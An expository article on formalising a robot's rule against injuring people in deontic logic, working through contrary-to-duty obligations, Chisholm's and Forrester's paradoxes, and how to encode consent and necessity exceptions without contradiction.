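# Contrary-to-duty obligations and defeasible deontic logic for rules that forbid robots to injure people

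## The injury rule, its test cases and the logic needed to read them

Most people would accept the rule "Never injure anyone, but if injury is unavoidable, minimise it" for a robot working near humans. The rule combines a prohibition with an instruction for when injury happens anyway. Logicians call such an instruction a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies once someone has broken another duty. People easily follow such obligations, such as paying for what they broke or apologising to a friend they hurt, but expressing these obligations in a formal language is much harder. In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that the most natural translation turns a seemingly consistent set of instructions into a contradiction. Specialists in deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, have disagreed about how to fix this ever since.

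Surgeons cut people open and rescuers break ribs without doing wrong, so a usable rule against robots injuring people needs exceptions as well as a fallback for violations. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the robot injures somebody and a further rule applies.

### Why anyone would want the rule in logic

The best-known rule forbidding robots to injure people is the First Law of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov published in the 1942 story "Runaround". It forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm "through inaction". It has no clause about consent or about what a robot should do after breaking it.

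Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, turned the same ambition into an engineering proposal. Human overseers choose an ethical code and write it in a deontic logic, and the robot performs an action only if there is a proof from the code that the action is permissible. Their worked example is an intensive care unit with two robots. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the other could delay a different patient's expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. Of the four candidate codes they compare, only the one that forbids both acts guarantees that neither happens. This result is unsurprising, but the check takes place before the robots work with patients.

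Their main argument is that proof gives better grounds for trust than testing, because testing a robot on case after case leaves open what it will do in the next one, whereas a proof covers every case that fits its premises. That is true, but the premises include facts about the world, which a robot can get wrong. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm a set of formal laws to obey while it pushed a cube around a grid. They found that errors in perception fed false facts to the legal reasoner. Similarly, a valid proof that an incision is permissible is little use if the robot has the wrong patient. Even so, people can inspect the derivation. Waldner and colleagues could audit the reasoner's verdicts, and the planner could discard an illegal push before the arm made it.

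Other methods make that kind of inspection difficult. A robot can learn norms from examples of good behaviour, but Shea-Blymyer (2021) points out in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* that it is then hard to enforce a particular norm directly, or to work out how a change in the training data will change the robot's norms. A developer can also build the norms into a reward, the number that a learning agent tries to maximise. For a home-care robot that reminds someone to take their medicine, helps them in and out of the shower and makes breakfast, a reward for finishing those tasks quickly is simple to write. A reward that also balances obligations against permissions is "full of pitfalls", according to *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which therefore keeps the robot's norms separate from its mission.

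In their 2006 proposal, Bringsjord and colleagues design for robots that take only permissible actions. They concede that this makes no provision for situations in which someone has already broken an obligation, which the injury rule needs. Their sketch of the First Law has the same limit. Under it, for any state of affairs injurious to a human, every robot ought to see to it that the state of affairs does not obtain. A surgical robot could therefore never operate on a patient, and light and heavy blows are equally forbidden.

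### Obligation, permission and possible worlds

In deontic logic, Op means that p is obligatory, Pp that p is permitted and Fp that p is forbidden, where p stands for a sentence. F and P can be defined using O. With ¬ for "not", p is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory (Fp means O¬p), and permitted when its opposite is not obligatory (Pp means ¬O¬p). If i stands for "the robot injures a person", the prohibition on injury is O¬i, or equally Fi.

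The choice of operator has practical effects. In Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (2016), the roboticist Matthias Scheutz imagines a kitchen robot that is ordered to lift a knife and walk forward while a cook stands in front of it. His laboratory's robot had a general rule that allowed it not to carry out an order if doing so could cause harm. This rule permits the robot to refuse, but a prohibition would be needed to make obeying wrong.

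Logicians define when these formulas are true using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. In some of these worlds, the ideal ones, everything that ought to be so is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) defines p as obligatory if it holds in all the ideal worlds, permitted if it holds in at least one, and forbidden if it holds in none. Standard deontic logic (SDL), the simplest modal logic of obligation, works this way. SDL also assumes that there is always at least one ideal world, so p and ¬p can never both be obligatory.

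A robot carrying a tray past a visitor in a hospital corridor might steer clear, bump the visitor lightly, or hit the visitor hard. Only the world in which it steers clear is ideal, so O¬i is true. O¬i stays true even if the robot hits the visitor, because its truth depends on the ideal worlds and not on what happened in the corridor. A logic of plain necessity cannot represent such violations, as Shea-Blymyer explains with the example of a car at a stop sign. If "the car stops" is a necessary truth, the car stops in every possible world, so it cannot violate the rule.

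SDL has no way to rank the light bump above the hard one, though. Both worlds are simply non-ideal, and Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, blame this for SDL's failure on rules such as "do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently". The literal SDL translation of that rule, like that of the injury rule, leads to a contradiction. Many repairs start from a conditional obligation, O(B/A), which reads "given A, it ought to be that B". With m for "the robot causes as little injury as it can", the duty to minimise becomes O(m/i). One way to interpret O(m/i) is to rank the worlds from better to worse, set aside those without injury, and check whether m holds in the best of the rest. In the corridor, the worlds with injury are the light bump and the hard one. The light bump is better, so O(m/i) holds, and it does not clash with O¬i.

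O(m/i) is a contrary-to-duty obligation because its condition is forbidden. Another is "if the robot has hurt someone, it ought to call a nurse", which has the same form as the example of the hurt friend in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*. The call comes after the injury, so a logic that keeps track of time could separate the duty to call from the duty not to injure. This would not work for O(m/i), because a robot minimises an injury in the act of causing it.

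A conditional obligation guides a robot only if an unconditional obligation follows from it, a step logicians call detachment. Factual detachment combines the conditional obligation with a fact. If the robot ought to file a report when it has injured someone, and it has injured someone, then it ought to file a report. Deontic detachment combines the conditional obligation with another obligation. If the robot ought not to file a report when it has injured no one, and it ought to injure no one, then it ought not to file a report. Each inference seems plausible on its own, but a logic that allows both without restriction implies that a robot that has injured someone ought both to file a report and not to file one.

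### Exceptions, violations and rules that can lose

A violation is an act against a rule that applies. An exception is a condition under which the rule does not apply, so the same act violates nothing. Prakken and Sergot illustrate the difference with regulations for holiday cottages. There must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The owner of a fenced seaside cottage has violated nothing. An inland owner with a white fence has obeyed the rule about colour but violated the ban on fences, and still owes any fine for that. An incision the patient agreed to falls under an exception, like the seaside fence, while the light bump in the corridor is still a violation, like the white fence inland.

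Defeasible rules are one way to write exceptions. When its conditions hold, a strict rule's conclusion always follows, whereas a defeasible rule's conclusion follows unless a stronger applicable rule opposes it. Suppose "the robot must not injure a person" is defeasible, and a stronger rule permits an incision to which the patient has consented. The robot may then make that incision, but the prohibition still protects everyone else. This is a strong permission, because a rule states it explicitly. A weak permission exists merely because no prohibition follows from the rules, and most hospitals would want an explicit permission before a robot cuts anyone.

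The duty to minimise injury must not defeat the prohibition on injury in the same way. If it did, the rules would permit a robot to strike a person as long as it minimised the injury.

### The rule set

Four sentences are enough to raise all the difficulties.

1. The robot must not injure a person.
2. If the robot injures a person, it must cause as little injury as possible.
3. A person's valid consent permits the agreed procedure.
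4. Injury that is needed to avert a much greater harm is permitted, or even required.

We call the first sentence the base prohibition, the second the least-injury duty, and the other two the consent exception and the necessity exception.

The everyday rule requires the robot to minimise "unavoidable" injury, and the least-injury duty differs only in dropping that word. A robot that swings its arm carelessly could have avoided hitting anyone, so the everyday rule, taken literally, gives it no reason to hit less hard. "Unavoidable" is also ambiguous. It can mean that every available action injures someone, or only that every action that achieves some important purpose does.

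"Injury" here means bodily damage, whether or not anyone is to blame for it. A surgeon's cut is therefore an injury, permitted by the consent exception. If the definition excluded such cuts, the exception would be unnecessary, but the least-injury duty would no longer apply to surgery, where patients have good reason to want it.

The base prohibition also covers less than the First Law, because it leaves out inaction. Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" shows the risk. Engineers remove the inaction clause from some robots, and such a robot could then drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight, and decide not to. In the four-sentence set, only the necessity exception can oblige a robot to step in, and only if it is read as a requirement rather than a permission.

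### Four cases

A surgical robot makes an incision in a patient who has validly consented to the operation. This injures the patient but breaches no rule. The robot still ought to cut no further than the operation requires.

A rescue robot finds an unconscious person whose heart has stopped and gives chest compressions, which may break ribs. Nobody can consent, so the justification has to come from necessity. When the robot starts pressing, it is uncertain whether i will turn out true, so whoever writes the rule must decide whether it covers a risk of injury as well as actual injury.

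Suppose a care robot sees a patient falling and can catch them only by gripping hard enough to bruise. The justification is again necessity, but here the harms being compared can be closer in severity. A broken hip is clearly a "much greater" harm than a bruise, but a soft landing on a carpet may not be. The robot also has no time to ask anyone. Bringsjord and colleagues want a robot to suspend its behaviour when its provers produce no verdict, so that human overseers can settle the matter. This is sensible for switching off life support but useless for a fall that lasts a second.

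In the remaining case, a robot turns without checking its surroundings and its arm strikes a bystander. The bystander has not consented, and there is no greater harm to prevent.

| Case | Ground for an exception | Breach of the base prohibition? | Least-injury duty in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consented incision | Consent | No | Yes |
| Chest compressions | Necessity | No | Yes |
| Catching the falling patient | Necessity | No | Yes |
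| Careless blow | None | Yes | Yes |

The last column shows that the least-injury duty follows a breach only in the case of the careless blow. In the other cases, despite the name "contrary-to-duty", it is an ordinary condition on something the robot is permitted to do. An encoding that activates the duty only when it detects a violation will therefore fail to apply it to the surgical robot.

### Six tests for an encoding

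Logicians already judge formalisms by lists of requirements. José Carmo and Andrew Jones drew up one for contrary-to-duty obligations, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to a broken promise. Among other things, the formal version should be consistent, be able to represent that a violation has occurred, and yield what the person actually ought to do now. Parent and van der Torre have collected benchmark examples and patterns of inference, including the detection of violations. The broken promise involves no exceptions, so a rule with exceptions for consent and necessity needs further tests.

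1. The encoding is consistent. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that acts on provable permission could prove any action permissible, including the worst one available.
2. A breach shows up as a breach. After the careless blow it must still follow that the robot was forbidden to injure the bystander and did so, however lightly the arm landed. When the prohibition disappears from the conclusions at this point, logicians speak of the drowning effect. Ordinary software has the same need: McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, mention a library database with the rule that books come back within three weeks, which is no use unless the database can also hold the fact that a book is late.
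3. A valid exception removes the breach. The surgical robot's record after the agreed incision should contain an injury and no violation.
4. The exceptional circumstance is not itself forbidden. Suppose an encoding makes every world without injury better than every world with one, and suppose patients consent only to operations that then take place. Consent then occurs in no ideal world, which by the definition of F makes consenting forbidden. This faulty result is a prohibited exception.
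5. The least-injury duty holds whenever the robot causes injury. Consent to an operation is not consent to a clumsy one.
6. An exception reaches no further than its ground. Consent to the removal of an appendix does not extend to a kidney, and the need for compressions ends when the heart restarts. The organ-harvesting robot in the intensive care example belongs here as well: killing one patient to save five does avert a greater harm, so a loosely written necessity exception would let it through.

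Most of these tests are easy to pass singly. A prohibition with no exceptions passes test 2 but fails test 3, because it also forbids operations. One that lapses whenever injury occurs passes test 3 but fails test 2. Passing both is harder because the formula i is true of both the incision and the blow, so the encoding has to distinguish them by the reason for the injury. Test 5 also requires that the same consent that lifts the base prohibition leave the least-injury duty in force, although both rules concern the same cut.

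## Checking the rule for contradiction in standard deontic logic

Two derivations show how literal SDL translations of such rules lead to contradiction. In 1984, James Forrester published the one that affects the least-injury duty, using the example of a murderer who ought to murder gently. Chisholm's derivation concerns duties that arise after a breach, such as calling a surgeon. Logicians still test new systems on both, and *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) works through each.

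### The axioms

SDL adds two axioms and one rule to ordinary propositional logic. The arrow → is the material conditional, so p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. It is therefore true whenever p is false.

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional ought to hold, and its first half ought to hold, then so ought its second half.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
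- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, so is Op.

Few people defend necessitation for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a convenience that keeps SDL within a well-studied family of modal logics. But necessitation and K together yield closure under consequence, which means that if p → q is a theorem, then so is Op → Oq. Necessitation turns the theorem p → q into O(p → q), and K turns that into Op → Oq.

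Closure is natural if "obligatory" means "true in all ideal worlds". If the robot stops in every ideal world, and stopping implies slowing down, then it slows down in every ideal world.

### Injuring gently

The sentence m, "the robot causes as little injury as it can", is also true of a robot that injures nobody. Forrester's argument needs a sentence that implies injury, so g will stand for "the robot injures a person, but as little as it can".

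1. O¬i (the base prohibition)
2. i → Og (the least-injury duty)
3. i (the robot injures a person)
4. Og (from 2 and 3)
5. g → i (minimal injury is injury)
6. Og → Oi (from 5, by closure)
7. Oi (from 4 and 6)
8. ¬Oi (from 1, by D)

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Together they mean that the robot ought to injure the person, because it ought to do so gently, and that it has no obligation to injure the person. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, reports that the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda called this puzzle the "deepest paradox of deontic logic" and that there is still no consensus on how to solve it.

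Closure applies only to theorems, so line 5 has to hold in every possible world, not just the actual one. *Sequent calculi and interpolation for non-normal modal and deontic logics* (2019) applies a decision procedure for SDL to Forrester's argument and finds no proof of the contradiction when line 5 is merely a factual premise. So if an engineer lists g → i among the facts of the current situation, an automated consistency check will pass, but only because the ideal worlds may then contain gentle injuries that injure nobody, which makes no sense. The contradiction returns if the engineer makes g → i part of the definitions or writes g as i ∧ m ("i and m"). The 2019 paper questions whether the version with i ∧ m is still Forrester's argument, since the informal version treats line 5 as a fact about the world. This doubt hardly matters for the robot, because a gentle injury is an injury by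 definition.

### Calling the surgeon

Let c stand for "the robot calls the surgeon". The rules forbid calling the surgeon when nobody is hurt, because the call takes the surgeon away from other patients.

1. O¬i (do not injure anyone)
2. O(¬i → ¬c) (if you do not injure anyone, do not call the surgeon)
3. i → Oc (if you injure someone, call the surgeon)
4. i (you injure someone)
5. O¬c (from 1 and 2, by K)
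6. Oc (from 3 and 4)
7. ¬Oc (from 5, by D)

Line 5 comes from deontic detachment and line 6 from factual detachment. Of these, Forrester's derivation uses only factual detachment, at its line 4, and relies on closure for the remaining steps.

In this list, the O covers the whole conditional in line 2 but only the second half of the conditional in line 3. Nothing in the English requires this difference, so the obvious response is to try the other placements of the O.

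| "If no injury, do not call" | "If injury, call" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬i → ¬c) | i → Oc | Contradiction |
| O(¬i → ¬c) | O(i → c) | "If injury, call" already follows from O¬i |
| ¬i → O¬c | i → Oc | "If no injury, do not call" already follows from i |
| ¬i → O¬c | O(i → c) | Both conditionals are redundant |

O(i → c) is redundant because i → c is true in any world without injury, and no ideal world contains an injury. For the same reason, O¬i also implies O(i → ¬c), that if the robot injures someone it ought not to call. Since O¬i implies both formulas, O(i → c) does not express the instruction to call after an injury. The second row of the table is dangerous as well as uninformative, because it still implies O¬c after the accident.

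Most programmers would probably write the third row, and it does yield Oc. However, ¬i → O¬c is true whenever i is true, so once the robot has hurt someone, "if no injury, call the surgeon" is just as true as "if no injury, do not call". The third row also implies that the robot ought to both injure nobody and call the surgeon, a result known as the pragmatic oddity.

### Moving the "ought" onto the gentleness

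McNamara and Prakken describe a repair for Forrester's puzzle that puts only the gentleness inside the obligation. Line 2 becomes i → Om. Since m does not imply i, Oi does not follow.

Forrester thought that a further principle blocks this repair. His version of line 2 is O(i → g), from which he derives i → Og by the principle O(p → q) → (p → Oq). Robinson (1986), in *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"*, lists a principle of detachment among what Forrester needs beyond SDL. Forrester's principle is far too strong. O¬i implies O(i → q) for any q, so the principle would make everything obligatory as soon as the robot injured anyone, gently or not. Any broken obligation would then produce a contradiction, not just the one in the gentle murderer case. The principle is therefore a poor reason to reject the repair.

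The obligations derived in SDL do not favour a light blow over a hard one. Of O¬i and Om, the light bump in the corridor breaks only the first, while the hard one breaks both. But m amounts to "either no injury, or minimal injury", so Om follows from O¬i by closure. So does the obligation to cause "either no injury, or the greatest possible injury", which the light bump breaks. Every injury violates endless derived obligations of this kind. A planner could still prefer the light bump by counting only the obligations that its designers wrote down, but that preference would come from the planner rather than the logic.

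The repair also does not solve Chisholm's puzzle. Calling the surgeon does not imply injuring anyone, so there is no injury to move out of the obligation.

### Dropping closure or dropping D

Closure is also criticized for an unrelated problem, Ross's paradox, in which "you ought to mail this letter" implies "you ought to mail it or burn it". Without closure, line 6 of Forrester's derivation fails. But Prakken and Sergot object that a person told not to kill must surely be able to infer that strangling is forbidden, and they would keep closure at least in a restricted form. A robot constantly needs such inferences. If its designers forbid injury, it has to work out that this covers crushing a hand in a gripper or dropping a tray on a foot.

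K and necessitation together yield closure, so dropping closure means dropping one of them. Giving up necessitation removes Forrester's contradiction but not Chisholm's, because Chisholm's depends on K.

Dropping D removes both contradictions in the strict sense, and people who believe in genuine moral dilemmas have their own reasons to drop it. The robot still has both Oc and O¬c, although nobody reading Chisholm's four sentences would think that it faces a dilemma. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the conflict also spreads to every other sentence. Oc and O¬c combine into O(c ∧ ¬c), and a contradiction implies every sentence, so by closure every sentence becomes obligatory, including "the robot hits the bystander again". *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) calls this deontic explosion. In terms of worlds, without D there may be no ideal world, and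 then every sentence is trivially true in all ideal worlds. Someone who drops D therefore has to weaken K or closure too.

### Dating the obligations

In a logic with dates, the robot's obligation about calling the surgeon can change once the arm strikes. Suppose the arm may strike at 10:01 and any call goes out at 10:02. At 10:00 the robot can still avoid the injury, so the best worlds open to it contain neither injury nor call, and it ought not to call (O¬c). Once the arm has struck, only worlds with an injury remain open. The robot calls in the best of those, so it now ought to call (Oc), and O¬c no longer holds. The two obligations never hold at the same moment, so they don't conflict with D. The breach is still recorded, because it remains true that at 10:00 the robot ought not to have injured anyone at 10:01.

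Restricted factual detachment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, allows the step from O(B/A) to OB only when A is settled, meaning in some sense beyond changing. Unrestricted factual detachment has the unwelcome consequence that a robot that is going to hit someone, but could still stop, already ought to hit them gently.

Restricting detachment works best when the repair comes after the breach. In Chisholm's own example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours, and ought to tell them he is coming if he goes. He would normally tell them before setting out, when he can still change his mind. A rule that a robot must alert a surgeon before it injures someone also puts the repair before the breach. José Carmo and Andrew Jones deal with such cases by treating what an agent has decided to do as settled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy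 objects that people cannot escape an obligation just by deciding to break it. This objection is serious for robots because, once a planner had committed to a path through a bystander, the robot's "actual" obligation would be to alert the surgeon, and the obligation to stop would remain only as an "ideal" one.

Attaching dates to obligations does not work for the least-injury duty because the breach and the secondary duty occur at the same time. As long as a robot about to squeeze someone's arm can still avoid the injury, the injury is not settled, so the duty to be gentle does not detach. Once the injury has happened, its severity is settled too, and the duty comes too late to reduce it.

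Dates do help in one situation, when an arm is moving too fast to stop before it hits someone but can still slow down. For a fraction of a second, the injury is settled but its severity is not, so restricted detachment yields a duty to brake. This reasoning covers only injury that has become unavoidable, so it does not apply to a robot that keeps squeezing someone when it could let go at any moment.

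### Separating acts from circumstances

Castañeda used one kind of sentence for the circumstances of an obligation and another for the act it requires. He allowed detachment from circumstances but not from acts. If the robot has injured someone, it is therefore obliged to call the surgeon, but its obligation not to injure does not imply an obligation to refrain from calling. This solves Chisholm's puzzle by giving up deontic detachment.

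It works less well for the gentle injury, where, as Prakken and Sergot observe of the gentle murder, the condition and the content of the duty are both acts. Labelling the first occurrence of "injures" a circumstance changes little, since a command to injure someone gently still implies a command to injure them. Joaquin tries to block this implication by applying "ought" only to imperatives. He argues that "minimal injury is injury" is a statement of fact, and that no principle leads from such a fact to a duty to injure. But the robot relies on the same sort of fact when it infers from "do not injure" that it must not crush a hand, so this repair, like dropping closure, would block that inference too.

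Some contrary-to-duty rules involve no acts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a car whose doors ought to be closed and whose warning light ought to come on if they are not. Robot safety standards could easily contain a similar rule about a guard door and a lamp. Treating the warning system as the agent is odd because it means assigning duties to a lamp circuit.

In 1988 Meyer proposed a more technical version, in which an act is forbidden if performing it leads to a state of violation. The rules about the surgeon are consistent in this system, but it also implies that any sequence of acts beginning with a forbidden act is forbidden. After an injury, then, both calling the surgeon and not calling are forbidden. Anglberger pointed out in 2008 that adding a counterpart of D to exclude such conflicts implies that no possible act is forbidden.

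### Turning the duty into a constraint

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) instead uses answer set programming, in which a program's rules determine a collection of possible worlds. Its encoding of Forrester's puzzle allows worlds without a killing and worlds with a gentle killing, but none with a killing that is not gentle. This removes the contradiction, and a planner that chooses among the allowed worlds will never choose a hard blow. However, the encoding makes gentleness a necessity rather than an obligation. If a sensor fault makes the arm hit someone hard anyway, the program cannot record the violation because none of its worlds matches what happened.

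## Deciding which clauses are exceptions and which apply after a breach

The least-injury duty and the consent exception are both conditionals, so their grammar does not show how each affects the base prohibition. Whoever encodes the rules must first decide which clauses lift the prohibition and which leave it in force. The field's vocabulary can mislead here, because *Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006) calls a contrary-to-duty obligation "a special kind of normative exception". It is not an exception in the sense defined earlier, since the broken prohibition still applies.

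### The cottage regulations

Prakken and Sergot wrote their holiday cottage regulations to separate the two kinds of clause. Each regulation has a counterpart among the robot's rules.

| Cottage regulation | Robot rule | Effect on the ban |
|---|---|---|
| There must be no fence | Base prohibition | This is the ban |
| If there is a fence, it must be a white fence | Least-injury duty | Leaves it in force |
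| If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence | Consent and necessity exceptions | Lifts it |

The inland owner with a white fence still owes the fine and the seaside owner owes nothing, but the regulations are unclear about an owner with a black fence by the sea. The colour rule still applies if it is taken literally, but not if it exists only to limit the harm of an illegal fence. This ambiguity matters for the robot because a patient's consent must not cancel the duty to cut as little as possible. Van der Torre (1997), in *Reasoning about Obligations*, removes the ambiguity with a variant in which an owner who has a dog ought to have a white fence, so the exception itself includes the colour requirement. A consent clause can limit the cut in the same way by permitting only the smallest incision that the operation needs.

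Van der Torre chose the dog because owners can decide whether to have one but not where the sea is. Consent is more like the dog, since a robot could try to persuade the patient to consent so that it can operate.

### Cancelling and overshadowing

Van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, named the two effects. A conditional obligation can cancel another obligation, which then has no force in that situation. A violation only overshadows the violated obligation, which stays in force but no longer guides action. For example, a speeding driver is still obliged to obey the speed limit, and may therefore have to pay a fine.

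Many of the tools for handling exceptions come from reasoning about facts, where only cancelling occurs. Birds normally fly, but that default no longer applies once we know that a bird is a penguin. A duty can still hold after it is broken, since a person who has been robbed still ought not to have been robbed. A designer who uses a logic of factual defaults for a robot's duties therefore has to add a way to represent overshadowing.

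Consent to an incision cancels the base prohibition for that incision, whereas a careless blow only overshadows it, meaning that the prohibition still applies but has been violated. Necessity is less clear. If someone breaks a promise in order to prevent a disaster, van der Torre counts the actual duty to keep it as cancelled but the "prima facie" duty as only overshadowed. "Prima facie" is the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for a duty that others can outweigh. Likewise, if a rescue robot breaks someone's rib, that person may still be owed something even though the robot acted correctly.

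### Filing a clause under the wrong heading

If a designer treats the least-injury duty as an exception to the prohibition on injury, a robot that assaults someone gently violates no rule. No robot can ever violate the prohibition under this encoding, because the only way to violate it is to injure someone, and injuring someone cancels it.

Now suppose the designer puts consent in a follow-up duty: "if the robot injures a person who has consented, it must keep to the agreed procedure". The surgical robot fulfils this duty by making exactly the agreed incision, but the base prohibition still applies, so every operation counts as a violation. A planner that minimises violations would leave all the patients untreated, because a robot that does nothing commits no violations.

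Some logicians have deliberately made the mistake of treating duties that follow a breach as exceptions. In the 1990s, L. T. McCarty, and separately Y. H. Ryu and R. M. Lee, modeled these duties with non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can remove an old conclusion. When someone breaks the primary obligation, the secondary obligation blocks the derivation of the primary one, so the logic never derives both and they cannot contradict each other.

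Prakken and Sergot reject this because an obligation still applies after someone violates it. A murderer who kills gently fulfils one obligation and violates another by the same act, and a logic that has removed "do not kill" cannot express the violation. Prakken and Sergot also deny that the two obligations compete. If you have promised to visit a friend for tea but your mother falls ill and needs her shopping done, you have to weigh one duty against the other. "Do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently" both apply, so nobody has to weigh them against each other.

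The disappearance of the primary obligation in such systems is the drowning effect. Parent, in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, traces the observation to Prakken and Sergot, who did not use the term, and applies it to exceptions too. In some systems, merely adding an exception to the rules removes the general obligation from the conclusions, even when nobody has said that the exceptional circumstance holds. A hospital that added a consent clause would then find that its rules no longer implied that the robot ought not to injure people. (The "drowning problem" in the literature on default reasoning is something else. There, a penguin's failure to fly wrongly stops us from presuming that it has wings.)

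Van der Torre objects that even when blocking gives the right answer, it does so for the wrong reason. The objection concerns Chisholm's original example but also applies to the surgeon example. "Do not injure anyone" and "if you injure no one, do not call the surgeon" together yield a general obligation not to call. Only the rule "if you injure someone, call the surgeon" stops this obligation from applying after an injury. Without that rule, a robot that has just injured someone ought not to call the surgeon, even though the obligation not to call rests on the assumption that nobody would be hurt.

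Blocking also fails if the ban on injury has its own condition, such as "while on the ward, do not injure anyone". The obligation not to call the surgeon then holds on the ward. The rule "if you injure someone, call the surgeon" is not more specific than a rule that applies on the ward, so specificity does not give it priority, and the robot ought both to call and not to call.

### Three conditions for overriding

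Parent's system ranks worlds separately by how ideal and how normal they are. Parent gives three conditions under which an obligation O(D/C) overrides a general obligation O(B/A) and so works as an exception to it.

- Conflict: B and D cannot both hold, given the background facts.
- Specificity: C implies A, but A does not imply C.
- Compatibility: B and C can both hold.

Tan and van der Torre proposed the compatibility condition in 1995. It stops duties that follow a breach from counting as exceptions, because they apply only when the general obligation is broken. Parent's main example is a rule of etiquette: do not eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, do. A guest can be served asparagus and still not eat with their fingers, so the asparagus rule passes. "If you kill, kill gently" fails because nobody can kill and obey "do not kill".

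An obligation then counts as violated if its condition holds, its content does not, and no overriding obligation has a condition that holds.

The base prohibition is O(¬i/⊤), where ⊤ is a sentence that is always true. Any condition that could be false is more specific than ⊤, so every case below depends on conflict and compatibility. Parent states the conditions only for obligations. To cover consent, we can extend them by saying that a permission conflicts with a prohibition if nobody could use the permission without breaking the prohibition.

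| Clause | Conflicts with ¬i? | Condition compatible with ¬i? | Exception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the robot injures, it must injure minimally: O(g/i) | Yes | No | No |
| If the robot injures, it must cause as little injury as it can: O(m/i) | No | No | No |
| If the patient consents, the robot may make the agreed incision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If the robot injures a patient who consents, the injury is permitted | Yes | No | No |
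| If a person's heart has stopped, the robot must give compressions | No | Yes | No |
| If a person's heart has stopped, injury from compressions is permitted | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The conditions handle both versions of the least-injury duty correctly. O(m/i) does not conflict with the prohibition, because a robot that injures nobody also causes as little injury as it can.

Of the two consent clauses, the one that mentions the injury in its condition does not work as an exception. A robot cannot injure a consenting patient and injure nobody, so under the compatibility condition the clause applies after a breach, and every operation counts as a violation. The condition of an exception should describe only the circumstances that justify the injury.

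The clause that requires compressions fails for a different reason. Compressions don't always break ribs, so "give compressions" does not conflict with "injure nobody". The prohibition stays in force, and the robot violates it if a rib breaks. The clause has to permit the injury as well as require the compressions.

The conditions can also give the wrong result when several clauses interact, because they compare obligations only two at a time. Van der Torre discusses a puzzle by Marvin Belzer in which an agent must not tell a secret to Reagan and must not tell it to Gorbachev, but must tell each of them if the other knows. A care robot could have similar rules about a patient's arms: do not grip the left, do not grip the right, but if you grip one, grip the other too, because pulling on a single arm twists the shoulder. "If you grip the left arm, grip the right" meets all three conditions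 for overriding "do not grip the right arm", and the same holds with the arms swapped. Both bans are therefore overridden when a robot grips both arms for no reason, so it violates nothing. Van der Torre thinks that an agent who tells both leaders has done wrong, and the robot surely has too. Merging the two bans into "grip neither arm" solves the problem, since gripping the left arm is incompatible with gripping neither.

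### A trap in the word "unavoidable"

In the everyday rule, the duty to minimise begins when injury is unavoidable. A designer might give this condition its own symbol, u, perhaps because the robot's planner calculates it separately. The background facts then link u to injury with □(u → i), which means that, necessarily, if injury is unavoidable, the robot injures someone. The duty to minimise becomes O(g/u).

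Checking O(g/u) against the base prohibition O(¬i/⊤) gives the following.

1. Conflict: g implies i, so g and ¬i cannot both hold. The condition is met.
2. Specificity: u implies ⊤, but ⊤ does not imply u. The condition is met.
3. Compatibility: Parent's definition tests this in propositional logic, without the background facts. Since u and i are separate symbols, u and ¬i are consistent. The condition is met.

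The least-injury duty therefore counts as an exception, although the designer never meant to write one. When u is true, a light blow violates nothing and a hard blow violates only the duty to be gentle, as in the gentle assault.

This happens because the definition uses the background facts only in the conflict condition. If we add them to the compatibility condition, that condition fails, as it should, because u, u → i and ¬i are inconsistent. Van der Torre's own version of the test also leaves out background knowledge, as a stated simplification. A designer who cannot change the test can write the condition as u ∧ i, which excludes ¬i without background facts. Replacing g with m also works, because m does not conflict with the prohibition.

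The specificity condition has the same gap, with the opposite effect. Suppose the base prohibition begins "if a person is within reach" and the consent clause begins "if a consenting patient is on the operating table". Everyone on the table is within reach, but this does not follow in propositional logic when the two conditions are unrelated symbols. The consent clause therefore does not count as more specific and does not override the prohibition, so operations are violations again. Repeating "within reach" in the consent clause prevents this.

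One could argue that unavoidable injury is an exception because a robot has no obligation to avoid what it cannot avoid. That is reasonable if somebody shoves the robot into a bystander, but much less so if the robot made the injury unavoidable by swinging its arm too fast. A designer who wants to excuse the shoved robot should write an exception for that case rather than use notation that creates a broader one.

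Repairing the test does not help if "unavoidable" means only that the robot cannot achieve some important purpose without injuring someone. The robot can still obey the prohibition by giving up the purpose, so □(u → i) is false, and O(g/u) meets all three conditions even with the background facts included. Because g includes injuring someone, a delivery robot would have a duty to bump gently into people whenever it could not otherwise keep to its schedule.

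### Questions for sorting a clause

The most useful test, taken from the cottage example, is whether anyone still owes a report, a penalty or an apology for the injury. If so, the clause probably applies after a breach, but only if that obligation arises from wrongdoing. Many hospitals would want a record of every incision, and requiring one does not make surgery an offence. The test is also less reliable for necessity, where even a justified injury may call for an apology.

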